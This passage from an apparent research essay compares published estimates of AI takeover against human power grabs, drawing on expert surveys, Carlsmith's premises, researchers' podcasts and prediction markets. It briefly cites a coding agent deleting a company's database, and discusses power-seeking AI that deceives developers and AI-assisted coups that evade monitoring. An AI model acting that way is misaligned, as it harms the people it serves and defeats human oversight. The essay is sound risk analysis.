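The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%, or between 16% and 18% allowing for rounding. The 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, far wider than the gap between the two estimates, so the panel's answers give no good reason to rank one risk above the other. The interval shows only how much the average might have varied with a different sample of experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies.

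Each risk had its own 100 points, so the risks didn't share a single pool of probability as they had in the 2020 survey. But partition dependence could still have affected how experts divided those points among the five levels of harm. Equal shares would put 20% on catastrophe for every risk, so a bias toward equal shares would make very different risks look alike. There are some signs of this in the results. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and environmental harm, at 12%, tied with weapons and cyberattacks. The low threshold for financial catastrophe might also explain these results.

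### What the experts were rating

Power centralisation and misalignment got nearly equal ratings, but the first category covers much more than coups, so the near-tie doesn't show that coups are about as likely as AI takeover. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that presents the results, lists "power centralization" among the five most severe risks. But the experts rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which the questionnaire defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, with greater inequality as a result. A company could concentrate power and resources in this way by selling a very good product.

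The experts' comments suggest that many of them had companies like that in mind. The research team published five comments on this risk, chosen partly because they represented views that several experts shared:

- One expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, by then mostly AI companies, had reached 38% of the index's value.
- Another worried that the global north would pull ahead of the global south.
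- Another expected rich AI companies to buy up land and other physical assets, driving up the cost of living.
- Another feared that dominant companies would squeeze out new AI laboratories.
- Another imagined three giant companies selling personal data to a government, which would use it for surveillance.

The last of these comes closest to a power grab, but even there nobody overthrows anyone.

A separate problem is the threshold for catastrophe, which experts could treat as met if harm killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. One expert, commenting on the related risk of unemployment, pointed out that ordinary economic change could easily meet the financial threshold. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

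A successful coup might not count as catastrophic on the scale the experts used. Its column for democratic norms lists the breakdown of democratic institutions and "authoritarian takeover" at level 4 (severe), while level 5 (catastrophic) requires "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If a president used AI to seize power in one country and might still lose it later, an expert who followed the scale would rate this at level 4, unless it also caused enough deaths or financial losses to reach level 5. The 18% could therefore leave out many futures in which someone seizes power, as well as include many without a power grab.

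*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the thresholds may not be equivalent. It suggests, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It also notes that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

The misalignment category is similarly loose. The questionnaire called it "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but defined it to include any AI system that acts against its users' goals or against ethical standards, which is broader than AI takeover. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task, and imagined the same thing happening to a government's airline passenger records and causing mayhem. Another expected many narrow AI systems to do economic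 and social damage by 2030, and thought this more likely than a single superintelligence. Some of the 17% therefore represents expensive accidents in which AI systems never gain lasting control.

### Overlapping risks and different raters

Some of the probability of AI takeover is probably counted under other categories. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, plan political strategy or copy themselves, and its definition includes mass harm from malicious humans and misaligned AI. An AI-enabled coup could fit there too. If the plotters used autonomous weapons and automated censorship, the coup could also fit in the categories for weapons and cyberattacks and for disinformation and surveillance. Experts could therefore count the same coup under different risks, or under several at once.

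The research team did not ask for the probability that at least one risk would turn catastrophic, and warns that such outcomes are probably correlated. The 18% for power centralisation and the 17% for misalignment therefore should not be added to get a 35% chance that one or the other causes a catastrophe by 2030.

The two figures also come from different groups of people, because experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew the subject. Of the 272 participants, 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in misalignment. Some may have claimed both, but at least 45 of the misalignment experts can't have rated power centralisation. People often choose a field because its dangers worry them, as the paper recognises, so the near-tie might show only that the two groups are about equally worried about their own subjects.

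One question avoided this problem by asking every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5% of experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Misalignment wasn't in the top five, so at most 21.6% can have chosen it. These answers are better evidence of how one group compares the two risks, but they measure concern rather than probability, and "power centralisation" still included the unfair distribution of benefits.

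With mitigations, power centralisation fell by 7 points to 11% and misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%. The experts seem to have found power centralisation slightly harder to reduce, but this is weak evidence that coups are harder to prevent than misalignment. One expert explained that the mitigations would target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust law works slowly. These are reasons to expect monopolies to last, and they have little to do with whether soldiers or machines would obey an illegal order. The research team also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have been imagining quite different policies.

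The five-year horizon limits the comparison further. Someone who expects AI capable of taking over the world to arrive in 2035 should give takeover almost no chance by 2030, even if they think it is likely later. Wealth and market power, by contrast, were already becoming more concentrated when the panel met. Over a longer period, the same experts might have given the two risks very different probabilities.

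Uncontrolled outcomes had no category of their own, though parts of them appeared under competitive dynamics, "multi-agent risks" and "loss of human agency and autonomy". One expert who rated loss of human agency named gradual disempowerment as one reason for putting the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. That estimate also covered "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched, whether through gradual drift or because a dictator succeeds in imposing them.

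## Estimates that individual researchers reasoned out

A few writers on AI risk have published the reasoning behind their probabilities, so readers can check what each figure includes. Their estimates for something close to AI takeover range from about 5% to 35%. Three of the writers also estimated the chance of a permanently bad future from any cause, and causes other than takeover account for 15 to 24 percentage points of that chance. None of the estimates separates human power grabs from wars, engineered diseases and bad collective decisions.

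### Six premises multiplied together

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the first version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He split the case for worry into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

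| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
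| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall estimate most. For the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need systems that behave well in the situations those systems encounter, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many problems, unless the systems were actively deceiving their developers.

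On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban some systems and companies might recall others. He still gave this premise 40% because early warnings often don't lead to a solution. More capable AI systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Some companies or governments might also keep using systems they knew to be dangerous, for profit or to keep up with rivals. In July 2021, one reviewer of the paper thought that correcting such systems would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed, partly because a power-seeking system would not emerge in isolation.

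Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. His low and high estimates for all the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. Modest changes could double the product. For example, raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% would give 10.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the answer. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to push the product down. They may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith tested for this by compressing the argument into three premises and giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Forecasters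 have since put their own probabilities on the same premises.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online forum post of Carlsmith's paper, raised the separate concern that readers tend to remember the lowest number in an author's range. The commenter's example was a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1% to 10%. According to the commenter, more than 80% of specialists thought the risk of existential catastrophe was above 10%. That claim relied on private correspondence, so outsiders can't check it.

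### What the 5% leaves out

In a footnote, Carlsmith excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways", so the 5% doesn't cover a dictator with obedient AI. He also leaves out catastrophes from misaligned systems that don't seek power. Even for power-seeking AI, he regards the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

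Carlsmith's numbers can still be used to gauge how often a power grab might be possible. He gives a 52% chance that APS systems will be feasible and strongly in demand. In 60% of those cases his third premise is false, meaning that safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. Those cases make up about 31% of all futures, six times the share that ends in catastrophe from misaligned AI. In many of them, a president or chief executive could have very powerful AI that obeyed them. If a power grab happened in one in ten of these futures, a figure invented here for illustration, the total would be about 3%, not far below Carlsmith's 5% for takeover. Power grabs could also happen in the remaining futures, for instance with weaker AI.

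The 5% includes some cases that look like other end states. Carlsmith doesn't require a single AI system to win. Many misaligned systems could compete with one another while humans lost all influence, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though no one person rules the world. This comes close to an uncontrolled outcome, because no AI system with unified aims would be in charge. He also suggests that misaligned AI might gain power by backing particular politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. A coup by an AI-backed dictator would count towards his 5% if the AI later disempowered everyone, including the dictator.

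### Subtracting takeover from the total

Paul Christiano, whose essay on AI failure supplied two scenarios for the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, has estimated a wider range of outcomes. On the Bankless podcast, as the news site Futurism reported, he spoke of "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". That remark combines two events, and in April 2023 he published separate figures for them:

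| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| by smarter AI that those systems go on to build | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

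Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. He reached his 46% for a spoiled future by adding 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future during a period of very fast change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Because these parts are separate, subtracting the 22% for takeover from the total is sound, and it leaves 24%. The same kind of subtraction fails for AI Impacts' surveys.

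Christiano's figures give very little information about how likely a human power grab is. One could fall under the 15% if it led to a permanent dystopia, or under the 9% if the person seizing power killed most of humanity. But most of the 24% could equally come from war, collective madness or bad decisions by elected governments. The 24% also leaves out dictatorships that later collapse and rulers whom AI later displaces.

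He also warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. On different days he might put the same probability at 33%, 50% or 66%. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job. He had thought only in passing about the other estimates, including those that matter most for comparing takeover with power grabs.

One person who replied to him used a different method and found a much smaller remainder. This respondent guessed that if people either solved alignment or lost the world to AI, there was a 60% chance that they would solve alignment first. The respondent gave catastrophes from misuse, such as new weapons, a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and set aside 33% for futures that fit none of these categories. The results can be reproduced by scaling everything down to the remaining 67%:

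- takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%
- misuse: 67% × 10% = 7%
- a good outcome: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%

The respondent's estimate for takeover is close to Christiano's 22%, but the respondent gives other catastrophes only 7%, compared with his 24%. The respondent thought the world was so robust that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano agreed that humanity would be hard to wipe out, but he thought the world was much less robust against other permanent failures. The two could disagree a good deal more than these figures show, because the 33% for unclassified futures is larger than the figure for takeover.

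### Twenty per cent, then 30% of the rest

In *My AI Opinions*, posted on Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026, Alexander (2026) reached a similar total in two steps. He began with the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given how much AI companies currently do about safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity.

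If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 30%) to the initial 20%, for a total of 44%.

The 24% can't be used as a probability for human power grabs, because it combines at least three kinds of future:

- AI systems that are only partially misaligned curtail humanity's potential for reasons of their own.
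- AI systems are aligned to a regime with abhorrent values.
- An engineered disease or a nuclear war ends things before superintelligence arrives.

Partially misaligned systems that took control but left people alive would count as an AI takeover, so the 20% is too low for AI takeover as a whole and the 24% is too high for power grabs. An abhorrent regime also doesn't have to begin with a power grab. If 6 of the 24 points were takeovers by partially misaligned AI and another 6 were power grabs, the ratio of takeovers to power grabs would be 26 to 6, or about 4.3, whereas dividing 20 by 24 gives 0.8. The post doesn't indicate how Alexander would divide the 24 points.

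Alexander gives his "p(doom)" as 20%. Many people would take that term to cover all existential catastrophes, but his own estimates put permanent losses at 44%. He considered lowering the 20% because he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, which might suggest 12%. He decided against it because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer and would mostly delay the danger. He also admits that he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

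### Conspiracies in companies and governments

*My AI Opinions* is more useful for its argument about coups than for its 24% estimate. Alexander accepts that as a company approached superintelligence, people in the company or the government would be tempted to align the AI to themselves and rule everyone else. But he can't think of a plausible way for a company to do this. The chief executive would need help from several people on the alignment team, and from security staff whose job includes noticing unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital's chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies and pass the deaths off as medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because too many people have to agree to them.

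He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks the public would have many chances to discover and stop it, at least in the United States.

The hospital comparison is persuasive if a plot needs many human helpers. It is weaker if a few people with access to the AI could change its loyalties while other AI systems did the monitoring, because far fewer people than in a hospital might then be able to refuse or inform on the plotters.

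Alexander also thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine. He argues that once AI has made everything abundant, a completely secure dictator would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. As people spread to other stars, most would be beyond his reach. Elsewhere in the post he calls dictatorship a "sub-existential" catastrophe. He could therefore think power grabs fairly likely and still give them only a small part of the 24%, because that figure covers only permanent losses. But a permanent dictator could waste most of humanity's potential without hurting anyone, for example by banning space travel or freezing his society's moral views.

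### A higher estimate for takeover, and a smaller remainder

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, put the probability of misaligned AI takeover higher, at about 35% with no deadline. He gave about 50% to anything going catastrophically wrong during the development of AI, which includes the 35% as well as authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who go on to do very bad things. Both estimates come from *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he and Shlegeris recorded about five months before releasing it.

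The difference is about 15 points, but Greenblatt didn't say how much of it was for power grabs. Other disasters might account for most of it, leaving little for the worst power grabs. But the chance of any power grab might be well above 15%, because he left out cases in which power became concentrated and then spread out again, or in which the people who held it behaved reasonably. His 50% also excludes takeovers by AI that turns out to be fairly reasonable. If the 35% includes some of those, the share left for everything else is a little larger than 15 points.

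Greenblatt clearly separates AI takeover from human power grabs. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he counts a takeover only if the AI systems go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. A general who stole a company's AI and used it to seize a country would not count. Neither would AI systems that gained their power through payment or trade and largely kept their side of the deals. Some forms of gradual disempowerment would therefore fall outside his 35%, even if AI ended up owning nearly everything.

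| | AI takeover, or the closest estimate | Permanent or catastrophic loss from any cause | Difference | Difference as a share of futures without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% | 46% | 24 points | 31% |
| Alexander | 20% | 44% | 24 points | 30% |
| Greenblatt | 35% | about 50% | about 15 points | about 23% |

Greenblatt's remainder is smaller partly because his takeover estimate is higher, which leaves fewer futures where something else could go wrong. If there is no takeover, all three put the chance of things going badly wrong somewhere between about 23% and 31%. This agreement is not strong evidence, because people who write about AI risk tend to know one another and read the same arguments. Carlsmith made a similar point about his own estimate, noting that the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for being worried about them.

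Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague and co-host, has put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. That matches Greenblatt's number but is a stronger claim, since Greenblatt's had no deadline. More recently, the episode summary for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), an August interview, gave Greenblatt's estimate as roughly 35–40% for some form of takeover by 2040. In the interview, he gave about 2033 as his median date for AI that beats humans at every job, so a 2040 deadline may cover most of the total takeover risk he expects.

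Shlegeris gave no probability for a human power grab, but he said on the Redwood podcast that AI takeover did not dominate his uncertainty about how well the future will go. He thought that harmful concentration of power among humans and terrible human choices about what to do with the future might each matter as much or more. This judgement depends on how bad the outcomes are as well as how likely they are, so someone could agree with it and still think takeover several times more likely than a coup.

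Greenblatt's estimates for the better futures show why Shlegeris worries about bad choices. Greenblatt guesses that even if humans stayed in control and remained sane, and countries about as democratic as France controlled most of the resources in space, people would achieve only 10–20% of the possible value, mainly because they wouldn't think carefully about how to use those resources. He doesn't include this loss in his 50%, although it would be enormous by his own standards.

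### How much the figures depend on prevention

All these estimates include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent a takeover. Alexander's 20% would be 50% if companies did only as much for safety as ordinary business incentives encouraged. Christiano thought the chance of human-built systems taking over would be about 50% instead of 15% if people made no effort to avoid it, though he wasn't sure that "no effort" was a coherent idea. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gave the widest range, from 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

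None of these authors gives matching estimates for power grabs, which limits any comparison. If the chance of a power grab given no AI takeover were 10% under every plan (again an invented figure), the unconditional probability of a power grab would be 9.3% under Plan A and 2.5% under Plan E. AI takeover would then be about 0.75 times as likely as a power grab under Plan A and 30 times as likely under Plan E. In practice, the conditional figure would probably also differ between plans. Measures such as outside inspection of AI companies might prevent both dangers, while better alignment alone would give a would-be dictator a more reliable tool.

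### Counting past cases instead

Another way to estimate the risk is to start from how often similar things have happened, without working through a particular scenario. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. One analyst collected dozens of reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), including species that humans displaced, earlier inventions that people feared, and consumer products with serious defects. Each gave a starting estimate, which the analyst thought people should adjust with other evidence.

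These starting estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The starting estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26% depending on the method.

The estimates depend heavily on which cases belong together. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so a simple frequency would be zero. To avoid this, the analyst used a standard statistical starting assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n dangerous inventions and no extinctions, it puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at:

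0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

The estimate is about 4.5% if someone counts ten dangerous inventions so far, but about 0.6% if they split the same history into 80.

The figures for control over resources come from equally loose comparisons. One was the share of land that humans use, since humans were once the newly capable species, and another was the share of the economy that governments and corporations control, since an organisation can be seen as a kind of superhuman agent. Critics objected that AGI would be unlike any earlier species or invention. One suggested comparing it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among other human species, because AI would compete with people more directly than people competed with elephants. The analyst looked into this and thought the rate might be similar to the rate for species in general, but found the evidence too unclear to give a number.

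The range of 5–60% is mostly an estimate of the share of resources AI would control, rather than the probability of AI takeover. The analyst says that it doesn't rule out human autonomy, since people might still decide what the AI does with those resources. The figure would be 60% if AI ran 60% of the economy on behalf of elected governments, if a dictator's obedient AI ran that share, or if misaligned AI had seized it. For the loss of human autonomy, the analyst offered only a rough guess that AI would erode it over about 10% of humanity's future.

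## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasters with measured track records have estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction, the chance that each of Carlsmith's premises is true, and the chance that large democracies will turn authoritarian. But the organisers of these exercises didn't ask them for separate probabilities based on who ends up in control. The closest estimates come from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. Its users think AI is more likely to entrench oppression than to wipe people out.

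### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with superforecasters and subject experts. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

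| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

These forecasts predate ChatGPT and don't cover who holds power afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, so AI rule over a surviving population would not count, and nor would a permanent dictatorship. But if a dictator used obedient AI to kill nearly everyone, the deaths might count as AI-caused even though no AI had taken over.

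Superforecasters and experts ended the tournament far apart, and it isn't clear how hard they tried to persuade each other. One participant later wrote that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own subgroup. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

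Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' record is the main reason to trust their lower numbers, but this result gives no reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. It is also weak evidence about either group's skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

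### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI and put their own probabilities on its six premises. They first answered alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters joined in, and it collected final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, set their medians beside his original figures:

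| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans lose power permanently | 40% | 5% |
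| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, as an overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians for these premises gives 42%, twice his 21%. They thought it quite likely that people would build powerful systems that were hard to make safe, but they expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

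The superforecasters' overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only about 0.2%. The product of medians need not match the median of people's overall answers. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether splitting the argument into premises had lowered their estimates, as critics of the method suspect.

In another set of answers, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline could explain some of the difference from 1%.

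The sixth premise is a value judgement as much as a forecast, which is one reason Carlsmith gives for not deferring to the superforecasters. Because their 1% includes this premise, it is also a poor estimate of AI takeover, since AI systems could gain lasting control without that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying their medians for only the first five premises gives about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the 5.4% that Carlsmith's figures imply. But dividing their overall estimate of 1% by their 40% for the sixth premise gives about 2.5%. Their probability for something like AI takeover by 2070 could therefore be from 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on which of their answers is used.

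Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, their record on long-term questions was less proven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

Good Judgment's questions followed Carlsmith's paper, so they left out human power grabs. With those included, the ratio between the risks of a power grab and an AI takeover might have looked very different from Carlsmith's. By the superforecasters' figures, powerful AI exists and safe systems aren't much harder to build in about 30% of futures (72% × 42%), close to the 31% from Carlsmith's figures. The same invented one-in-ten chance of a power grab in those futures would again give about 3%, which is higher than any of the superforecasters' possible figures for takeover.

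### Democracies that turn authoritarian

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The institute says the panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The May–June 2026 round included a question about authoritarian government, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

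The institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be classified as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index by 2040. China and Russia are the only two now. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. But assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two more countries would join them and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

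That 25% is a forecast of how countries will be governed, regardless of the cause. An elected government could lose its democratic rating over ten years by harassing newspapers and packing courts, without a coup and with little help from AI. A coup in a smaller country wouldn't affect the count, nor would a Chinese or Russian government using AI to make itself permanent.

The 25% figure is also conditional on rapid progress, which the institute describes as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Making it unconditional would require the experts' probability of rapid progress. The panel's best-known number on that subject is the average expert's prediction that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. This is easily misread as the probability of rapid progress. The institute originally reported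 it as a plain probability and corrected the wording after criticism, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Multiplying 25% by 23% to get about 6% would repeat the mistake, and would also leave out democracies that fail under slower progress.

Many of the experts were probably assessing a scenario they didn't expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert dated AGI to 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

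The same 2026 round had no question about AI takeover to compare with the 25%. It did cover AI-caused catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity:

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures, and they don't separate disasters caused by AI from those caused by people using it. A war fought with AI weapons under human control might count, but a bloodless AI takeover would not. The panel's answers about smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, came closer to separating the two. Respondents most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often mentioned people deliberately weaponising AI. But people can launch cyberattacks too, and a disaster on that scale needn't change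 who governs.

### Five worlds

Barak and his fellow computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched five possible futures in a 2023 blog post. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, gave no probabilities, but Metaculus users have since supplied some. The latest archived copy of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) that shows all five figures dates from 4 July 2025, when 230 people had answered:

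| World | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress soon runs out of steam, and AI's effects are limited | 11.8% |
| Futurama | AI remains a tool and does far more good than harm | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | AI remains a tool, but it expands surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and removes people's ability to refuse orders | 24.7% |
| Singularia | AI systems improve themselves, become independent of people and treat them kindly | 20% |
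| Paperclipalypse | AI systems become independent of people and cause human extinction | 16.5% |

Archived copies from later in 2025, when there were 245 forecasters, show only the three most likely worlds. In those copies, Metaculus users gave AI-Dystopia between 24.4% and 26.3%. Paperclipalypse wasn't in the top three, so it must have been below about 19%. No archived distribution from 2026 is available.

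Forecasters gave AI-Dystopia 24.7% and extinction through misaligned AI 16.5%, which would make oppression about one and a half times as likely as extinction. AI-Dystopia came out ahead because forecasters thought AI was more likely to remain a tool than to become independent. They gave the two worlds where AI remains a tool 51.8% in total, compared with 36.5% for the two worlds with independent AI. In both pairs, the bad world got a little under half of the total.

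AI-Dystopia covers much more than a human power grab. Lawful companies could cause all the surveillance, unemployment and inequality it describes while elections continued as usual. The machines' inability to refuse orders comes closest to a coup, since a plotter who controls them doesn't need to persuade soldiers. But Aaronson and Barak don't require that anyone seize power, and they note that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

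The five worlds also omit some of the cases that matter most here. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence doesn't fit AI-Dystopia, where AI is no more revolutionary than industry or computers were. Misaligned AI systems that ruled over living people wouldn't fit Singularia, where AI treats people well, or Paperclipalypse, where it kills them. Aaronson and Barak deliberately described extremes and said that the real future might be a mixture or something else.

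The 16.5% may be too high. In January 2025, the median answer to the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* was 1%, even though its deadline was fifty years later than the five-worlds question's. Only 44 people answered, and their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high probabilities. Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed options, may also have pulled the five-worlds figure up towards 20%.

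On Manifold, where people bet play money, two markets on the same five worlds disagree sharply:

| | Date of copy | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Paperclipalypse ÷ AI-Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% | 0.67 |
| Manifold, first market | December 2025 | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 0.78 |
| Manifold, second market | May 2025 | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 3.3 |

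The first market is *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and the second is *Which AI future will we get?*, both on Manifold. Traders in the two markets gave identical figures for the two worlds where AI remains a tool. They disagreed about whether independent AI would be kind, and that alone made the ratio four times as high in one market as in the other.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

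Metaculus has scheduled the five-worlds question to resolve on 1 January 2050. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be around to score the answers. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore give Paperclipalypse 0% and share its probability among the other worlds. If she believed the July 2025 distribution, she would raise AI-Dystopia from 24.7% to about 30%. Metaculus users clearly haven't gone that far, but any move in this direction makes oppression look more likely relative to takeover than they think it is. The incentive to underreport is weaker for human power grabs, because people could still score a forecast after most of them.

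Long deadlines weaken the incentive to be accurate even if everyone survives. Both Manifold markets run until 2150. At 5% annual interest, a payout of 100 in that year is worth about 0.25 today. When someone asked in the first market why anyone would bet, another user suggested that a trader might expect the perceived probability to rise, which is a prediction about other people's opinions about AI.

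Someone also has to judge which outcome has occurred. Manifold's moderators will decide the first market based on their own opinions. The creator of the second plans to use the market's own prices as a guide unless they seem mistaken or manipulated, and calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) proposed a "resolution council" to judge questions that have no clear source for an answer. Such a council might work for questions about concentrated power, because survivors could debate whether a ruler had become impossible to remove, but its members might not feel free to answer under a real dictatorship.

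Platform users also choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast on five speculative worlds may be unusually interested in AI disasters or unusually keen to argue against them. Unlike superforecasters, they don't need a good record to take part. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, covers power more directly, including how much AI companies will have. But unless a question says otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI hasn't caused extinction, so their answers can't be compared directly with an unconditional probability of AI takeover.

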